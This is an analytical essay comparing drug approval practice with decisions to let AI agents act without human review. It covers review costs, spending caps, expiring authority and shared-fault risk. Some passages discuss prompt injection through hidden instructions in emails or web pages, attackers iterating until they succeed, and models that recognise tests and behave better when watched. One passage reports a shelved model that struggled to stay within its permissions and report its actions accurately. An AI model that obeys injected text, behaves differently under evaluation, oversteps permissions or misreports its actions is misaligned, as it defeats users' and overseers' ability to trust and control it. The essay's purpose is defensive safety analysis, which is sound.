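Deleting production data scores as the safest of the four actions, and every score is below the level that would normally cause concern. This happens because the scale stops at 3, so losing a company's customer records counts as only six times as bad as a wrong time in a draft, when the real ratio could be many thousands. A panel of doctors rating one drug may avoid the problem because most of the drug's risks are broadly similar in size. The possible harms from an agent's actions vary far more, so the developer should estimate losses in money or hours where possible and set an absolute limit on the worst loss.

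Letting an AI agent draft a calendar change without asking first removes almost no protection, because the user still has to accept the draft. Nobody knows how often users notice a wrong draft, but knowing would not change the decision to drop approval for drafting, because asking permission to write the draft would not help them notice. Letting the agent also make the change and notify the guests would need a separate assessment.

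For email, the comparison with existing practice does most of the work. Suppose approving a message takes 15 seconds and the user's time is worth $30 an hour. Approving 1,000 messages then costs about $125. Suppose also that two of the 1,000 would do harm. A reviewer who catches 13.6 percent of them, like Anthropic's testers, prevents 0.27 harmful emails. One who catches 39 percent, like the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me*, prevents 0.78. Review pays for itself only if the average harmful email costs more than:

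$125 / 0.27 = about $460 with the weaker reviewer

$125 / 0.78 = about $160 with the better one

Giving a friend the wrong train time costs less than either amount, while sending a client's tax return to the wrong person probably costs more than both, so the developer doesn't need to know exactly how good the reviewer is to decide either case. The sensible decision is like a partial switch, in which the agent may send short messages about arrangements on its own but needs approval to send anything from a private file.

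The result is much more sensitive to the number of harmful emails. If 20 in 1,000 were harmful instead of two, the thresholds would fall to about $46 and $16, and many ordinary messages would be worth reviewing. So the developer should first pay to measure that number by following up a random sample of sent emails.

A daily spending cap limits the total loss only if someone notices the problem soon. An agent capped at $200 a day that misreads a standing instruction could spend $6,000 before the user looks at a monthly statement. To find out how long people take to notice, a company could recruit volunteers, put an unexplained but refundable $1 charge on their accounts at a random time, and count the days until they object. People overlook small charges more easily than large ones, so the test would probably overestimate the delay, which is safer than underestimating it.

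The developer could also avoid needing the study by adding a second cap that limits the loss to $400 in any calendar month, however inattentive the user is. A smaller pack size similarly makes a drug acceptable without better evidence about how people behave.

Dropping review for deletions of production data has the smallest benefit and risks the largest loss. If a company deletes production data 20 times a year and each approval takes five minutes, dropping review saves 100 minutes a year. A year without a mistake would be compatible with an error rate as high as almost 14 percent, and ten years without one with a rate as high as 1.5 percent. No company will wait ten years for evidence that would still be inadequate, so the developer should keep the review.

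It may be better to change the action, so that the agent hides the data for 30 days instead of deleting it and a person approves the final deletion. If the hidden data can be restored, the worst error would then be a temporary outage. Engineers can test restoring it a hundred times in an afternoon on a copy of the database, including cases where other people changed related records while the data was hidden.

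## Differences between medicines and AI agents that limit the comparison

A drug study stays useful because the drug's contents stay the same from year to year, whereas the model behind an AI agent may be in use for only a few months. An agent can also harm people who never chose to use it, obey instructions that a stranger has hidden in an email, and behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Most of these problems have parallels in medicines, and regulators have found partial solutions to some of them.

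### Models that change within months

*Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026), a report on an expert workshop, contrasts the stable chemistry of drugs with AI systems that change over time and depend on their setting. Researchers can measure the effect of a drug or an AI system without understanding how it works, but the result for an AI system may soon be out of date.

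A familiar drug can become a different product when its formulation changes. Sulfanilamide, an early sulfa drug, had a good safety record as a tablet and a powder. In 1937 an American company sold it as a liquid, using a toxic solvent it had not tested, and more than 100 people died, as the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) recounts. The earlier evidence about sulfanilamide was correct, but it did not cover the solvent. Similarly, evidence about an agent may not cover the same agent with a new model or tool.

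A newer model is not always better at staying within its permissions. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (October 2026) reported that OpenAI had shelved its latest model after tests raised concerns about whether it followed instructions and stayed within its permissions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra had improved at sustained, difficult work but still had weaknesses in handling permissions and reporting its actions.

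The FDA already has a procedure for medical devices whose AI software changes. A company applying to sell such a device can include a "predetermined change control plan", which lists the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make the listed changes without a new application, but it has to follow the plan exactly, as the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain. The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

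A similar plan for an email agent might let the developer replace the model if the new one passed a fixed test of whether it knows when to ask a human. If the new model failed, the agent would go back to asking a human before sending each message. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026), a review, also recommends setting update procedures in advance.

Predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) suit small, foreseeable changes better than a new model, which may change everything the agent does. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that most makers of AI devices don't use these plans. The researchers called this a missed opportunity, but some companies may find it hard to describe future changes precisely enough.

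The company selling an AI product may not control the model inside it. In an August 2026 discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, the FDA asked how manufacturers could detect and respond to updates by the model's developer. One answer is to rerun the same tests every night, which the consultancy Innolitics says it proposed to the agency in 2024 (*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, 2026). This is cheap, but it only detects changes that affect the results of those tests.

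Repeated small updates can also add up to a large change, a problem the Ada Lovelace Institute calls "predicate creep" in medical devices. The FDA clears some devices because they resemble one already on sale, and after several generations the newest may have little in common with the original. Suppose an agent asks for help in 99 percent of the cases that need it, and each update is allowed to be up to half a percentage point worse than the last. After six updates the agent could be asking in only 96 percent of those cases, missing four times as many as before. Comparing each version with the original would prevent this.

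### Authority that expires

A developer could also make the agent's authority lapse when the evidence for it no longer applies. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a system that does this automatically. A trading agent might have permission to trade alone because it did well in tests with ordinary market volatility. If volatility rises beyond what the tests covered, the system can lower the agent's trading limit or require human approval, even though the agent hasn't changed.

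The system also covers actions that have been approved but not yet carried out. It numbers each change in authority. If the agent receives approval for an order under number 41 and its authority is then reduced under number 42, the software rejects the old approval when the order reaches the broker. Shajari tested the design only in scripted scenarios with simulated trading, which showed that the software can apply its rules but not whether those rules prevent losses.

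Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, propose something similar for robots. Permission covers one robot, one type of task and one site. A good record in a hospital doesn't count towards permission to work in a private home. A robot that learns on site cannot reach as high a level of autonomy as one with frozen software. If a robot stops meeting the conditions, the system suspends its permission and lowers its autonomy by one level without waiting for a human decision.

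For one middle level of autonomy, they suggest at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 human interventions per 100 hours, or one intervention in total. This is too short to establish that rate. By the rule of three, even 400 hours without any intervention are compatible with a rate of:

3 / 400 = 0.75 per 100 hours

That is three times the limit. Showing that the true rate is below 0.25 would take about 1,200 hours (50 days of continuous work) without an intervention. If a new model arrived every few months, the robot would spend much of each model's life under supervision. Eide and Holt work for a company developing these standards, and they acknowledge that the thresholds are proposals that have not been empirically validated.

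Developers can repeat tests of an AI agent much faster than drug companies can repeat tests of a medicine, because they can run thousands of cases at once. But a trial with real users still takes time. The statin trial TACTiC lasted six months, and an AI model tested for that long might be obsolete by the end.

Some of the evidence would still apply after the model is updated. The time users take to notice a strange charge depends mostly on the users, so a developer need not measure it again for every update. But users may pay less attention as the agent improves, so this evidence also needs an expiry date, though a later one than evidence about the model itself.

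Expiry would also give developers a reason to finish their studies, because an agent's permission would end on a fixed date unless they produced the promised results. In its discussion paper, the FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for more monitoring afterwards. Innolitics supports the idea, arguing that monitoring catches failures no earlier study could predict. But *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to further research.

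### Harm to people who did not choose the agent

Antibiotics are the clearest example of a drug that can harm people who never take it, because their use promotes resistant bacteria that can spread to others. An actual use trial cannot measure this harm, because every participant might recover without side effects while resistance builds up across the population.

Regulators do allow some antibiotics to be sold without a prescription, though. American shops sell antibiotic ointments for minor cuts, and British pharmacies have sold chloramphenicol eye drops this way since 2005. A small amount on the skin or in the eye exposes far fewer of the body's bacteria to the drug than a course of tablets does. The risk to other people therefore depends on how an antibiotic is used, and a partial switch can account for this by covering only some uses.

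Prescribers also protect the public interest imperfectly, because their own patients ask them for treatment. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimates that at least 28 percent of antibiotic prescriptions outside hospitals are unnecessary. The conflict of interest is greater for a personal AI agent, because the user who approves an action also benefits from it.

Suppose 200,000 people let their agents book restaurants, and each agent reserves three tables and later cancels two. The users like having a choice, but restaurants have to deal with 400,000 cancellations. Requiring users to approve each booking would not help much, because those who want more choice will approve all three. A study of satisfied users wouldn't reveal the problem either.

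Researchers would have to survey the restaurants to find such harm. A booking service could limit it by refusing to let one person hold three tables for the same evening.

### Manipulation by others

Pseudoephedrine relieves a blocked nose, and most people can take it safely, but criminals can turn it into methamphetamine. Since 2006, American buyers have had to ask for it at the counter, show identification and sign a log. Federal law limits each person to buying 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams in 30 days at a shop. These restrictions address deliberate misuse by people who understand the product, not mistakes by buyers who misunderstand the label.

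People evaded the limits by recruiting others to buy for them. Ten buyers can collect 90 grams in 30 days without any of them exceeding the 9-gram limit. Many states adopted electronic logs shared between shops, which stop one person from exceeding the limit by buying at several shops but don't stop a group. Oregon and Mississippi went further and required a prescription, but both have since dropped the requirement.

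The purchase of pseudoephedrine for drug labs is only a partial parallel to the misdirection of AI agents. The buyer knows what the drug is for, but when a hidden instruction in a web page misdirects an agent, the user is the victim. A closer case is the 1982 Tylenol poisonings, in which seven people in the Chicago area died after someone put cyanide in capsules. The FDA then required tamper-resistant packaging for most over-the-counter medicines. An agent that handles email can't be sealed like a bottle, because it has to read messages from strangers.

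Attackers also learn from failure. A drug's side effects do not become more common because somebody has studied the trial results, but an attacker can keep changing a hidden instruction until it works. Anthropic's outside testers had no successes in 720 attempts against three Claude models. By the rule of three, this is compatible with a success rate of about 0.4 percent. If an attacker could make 1,000 attempts at that rate, the chance of at least one success would be:

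1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰⁰ = 98 percent

The 0.4 percent figure is also too low, because many of the attempts were repeats and future attackers may use methods the testers did not try.

A low attack success rate in tests is a poor reason to give an agent dangerous permissions. Limits on the effects an agent can have, like the ones Wei and Xiong propose, are safer because they hold even when the agent has accepted an attacker's instruction.

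Innolitics reports that the FDA's proposed tests for medical AI include hidden instructions and emotional manipulation, and that refusing too many legitimate requests also counts as a failure.

### One error across millions of users

A contaminated batch can injure many people at once, even if the drug itself is safe. Manufacturers put a batch number on each package so they can recall the bad tablets and leave the rest on sale. A company may make hundreds of batches of a drug, but millions of users may depend on the same AI model. *Safe before sale* warns that many products built on one model share a single point of failure.

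Suppose 1 million agents each send one invoice a day, and each invoice has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong. The harm depends heavily on whether the errors occur separately or all come from one shared fault.

| | Separate errors | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average wrong invoices a day | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong invoices on a typical day | About 100 | 0 |
| Wrong invoices on the worst day in 27 years | About 140 | 1,000,000 |

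An AI agent might have a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of producing a wrong invoice for any given user. If errors occurred independently, a trial with 1,000 users for 30 days would produce about three wrong invoices. If they all came from a shared fault that affected every user at once, the trial would have a 99.7 percent chance of showing none. The system with the shared fault would be more dangerous, but it would usually have fewer errors in its trial record.

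A staged release is the nearest equivalent to testing a batch. A developer could give an update to 1 percent of users and wait a day before releasing it to everyone, so that a faulty update would affect 10,000 invoices instead of a million. A staged release doesn't help when all the agents encounter the same new problem at once. If a large supplier changes the layout of its bills, agents that had worked well for months might all start reading the wrong line as the total.

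The developer would need a limit on the whole service as well as on each user. For example, software could pause invoicing if the average amount suddenly doubled. Even a fast shutdown may come too late, because a million wrong invoices can go out in minutes and turning off the agent won't recall them.

### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour, whereas a drug does not change because it is in a clinical trial. The people taking the drug might behave better during a trial, but researchers can at least measure the drug with a blood test.

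In 2024, Carpenter and Ezell described this as a concern about how training might affect advanced models. During 2025 and 2026, developers and outside evaluators reported that several leading models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that a scenario looked like a test. In some experiments, models behaved better when they appeared to believe they were being tested. The effect varied between models and tests. A model that doesn't mention a test may still have recognised one.

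Suppose a model always behaves correctly in the share *d* of test cases that it recognises, and behaves normally in the others. Then:

measured failure rate = (1 − d) × failure rate in normal use

If the model recognises 90 percent of the cases as tests and never fails on those, but fails 2 percent of the time in normal use, the test will show a failure rate of only 0.2 percent. Adding more cases of the same kind would narrow the margin of error without bringing the estimate closer to 2 percent.

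A result with no failures is also weaker evidence when the agent recognises that it is being tested. An agent that correctly asks for help in all 3,688 risky test cases would normally meet a 99.9 percent target. If it recognised 95 percent of them as tests, only about 184 would provide evidence about normal use, enough for a target of about 98 percent. The calculation is harder in practice because nobody knows exactly how many tests a model has recognised.

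Car regulators have dealt with vehicles designed to behave differently when tested. In 2015 American authorities accused Volkswagen of installing software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers had noticed the discrepancy by measuring cars' emissions on the road. AI developers can similarly make tests more realistic and check whether the results match a sample of real work.

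In one test method, which the FDA's discussion paper calls shadow deployment, the AI receives real cases and researchers record its output but don't use it in patients' care. Similarly, an office agent could receive a user's actual emails and propose replies that the software never sends. The agent's first decision would be realistic, but during a long task the agent might detect the test because nobody would ever answer its messages. Checking a random sample of real actions after release avoids this problem, but it allows some harm to happen first.

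Collecting more of the same evidence can't fix this difference between drugs and models. Tests followed by checks on real messages may be enough for a model that sends emails about lunch. But if a model can permanently delete a company's records, its first failure in normal use could be disastrous, so protection has to come from backups and software limits that still work if the model misbehaves.

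### An open range of actions

An over-the-counter drug's label lists a few uses, while someone can ask an agent to do almost anything its tools allow. American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for uses the FDA never reviewed, but a switch to over-the-counter sale covers only the uses on the new label.

Developers can narrow the question for agents too, by approving types of action. They could start from the FDA's discussion paper, which places each function of an AI device on a grid, as *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains. One axis measures how independently the software acts, from offering information to acting without supervision, and the other measures how serious an error could be. Innolitics describes one of the FDA paper's examples, in which prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke,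 even if the AI acts alone in both cases.

The grid doesn't specify how much evidence each function needs. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA has not matched positions on the grid to particular tests or proposed a separate framework for agents. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the discussion paper is not guidance or policy.

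An action type must also be narrow enough to test. "Run a command on the computer" is too broad because a command can do anything from listing files to erasing them, while "send an invoice for an amount the client has already accepted" is narrow enough. But a very narrow permission may be useless, since the agent would have to stop whenever a task differed slightly from the description.

Approving actions one by one also misses dangerous combinations, such as reading a private file and then opening a web page. Twenty approved types of action form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Testers cannot examine them all equally, so they should start with combinations that move private data outward or turn a reversible action into an irreversible one. Pharmacists who check for drug interactions have an easier job, because a patient usually takes a few drugs, while an agent may use dozens of tools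 in an hour.

### Proposals for an FDA for AI

Most scholars who compare AI regulation with drug regulation have asked whether a government should approve a model before its release. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2023) recommended requiring approval for foundation models (general-purpose models that developers use to build other products) and further approval for some high-risk applications. It argued that approval works best once a risk is identifiable but before it can spread. The AI Now Institute (2024) thought the FDA's approach suited particular applications better than general-purpose models, because nobody can list in advance all the harms a general-purpose model might cause.

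AI Now's approach is more useful for decisions about an agent's authority to act. Whether an agent can safely send invoices depends on its tools, its instructions and what happens when it makes a mistake. Testing the model alone covers little of this. But the Ada Lovelace Institute's concern about shared failures still applies, since approving each product separately could miss a fault in the model they all use.

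Carpenter and Ezell wrote that drug approval assumes a regulator can identify the product and the company, measure the risks, observe the tests and stop people from avoiding the rules. They thought the most advanced AI models fitted these conditions poorly, especially because there is no long record of the models' worst harms from which to calculate probabilities. Red-teaming could help, but testers tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Banks' stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis had the same weakness, because they did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

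Their objections are weaker for an agent that sends invoices. The action is easy to identify, a wrong invoice is a familiar harm, and a developer can collect thousands of cases. Enforcement is still difficult if people can download a model and run it themselves. All of their objections still apply to rare and catastrophic harms, such as an agent helping to disrupt a power grid.

They did not conclude that approval was impossible, and suggested that governments could learn from lighter rules first, as the United States did before it required approval for new drugs. *Certified Safe* (2024) was more favourable to approval and urged governments to seriously consider it for the most advanced models. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argued that an AI scheme could be more flexible than earlier ones if agencies had the power to adjust the rules. This may be too hopeful, because the FDA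 already had authority over medical devices and years of experience with AI in them, yet in August 2026 it was still asking for comments on how to assess generative AI. Covington warned that formal policy could take months or years.

In 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order requiring advanced AI to be "proven safe" before release, and compared this with FDA review (Center for Data Innovation, *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, 2026). The White House then appeared to retreat. In October the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton also called for FDA-style approval of AI. He said that convincing the FDA to approve a new drug takes about a billion dollars' worth of work, and that AI should face at least a similar requirement (Shibu, *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*,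 2026).

Critics worry about the cost of an AI regulator and the power it would give officials. The Cato Institute (2026) argues that a regulator could punish companies the government dislikes, especially since models produce speech. This is a serious objection to giving officials broad discretion over which models people may use, but a weaker one to a published test for one type of action, because a company could show that it had met the same target as its competitors.

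*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* uses beta blockers, a class of heart drugs, to argue that slow drug approval does harm. The FDA approved propranolol in 1968, three years after Europeans could get it, and did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. The article cites estimates that delays to these drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. The Ada Lovelace Institute's history includes an opposite example, thalidomide, which the FDA refused to approve in the 1960s and which caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere. Neither case can establish whether drug approval is too strict overall.

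Delay also does less harm when the decision is only whether to remove a gatekeeper. A patient waiting for propranolol's approval could not get the drug, but someone waiting for an over-the-counter switch can still get a prescription. Likewise, if a developer delays letting an agent send invoices alone, the agent can still prepare them for the user to read and approve one by one. Delay does more harm when the work must happen while the user is asleep, or when the user finds the approval step hard to use.
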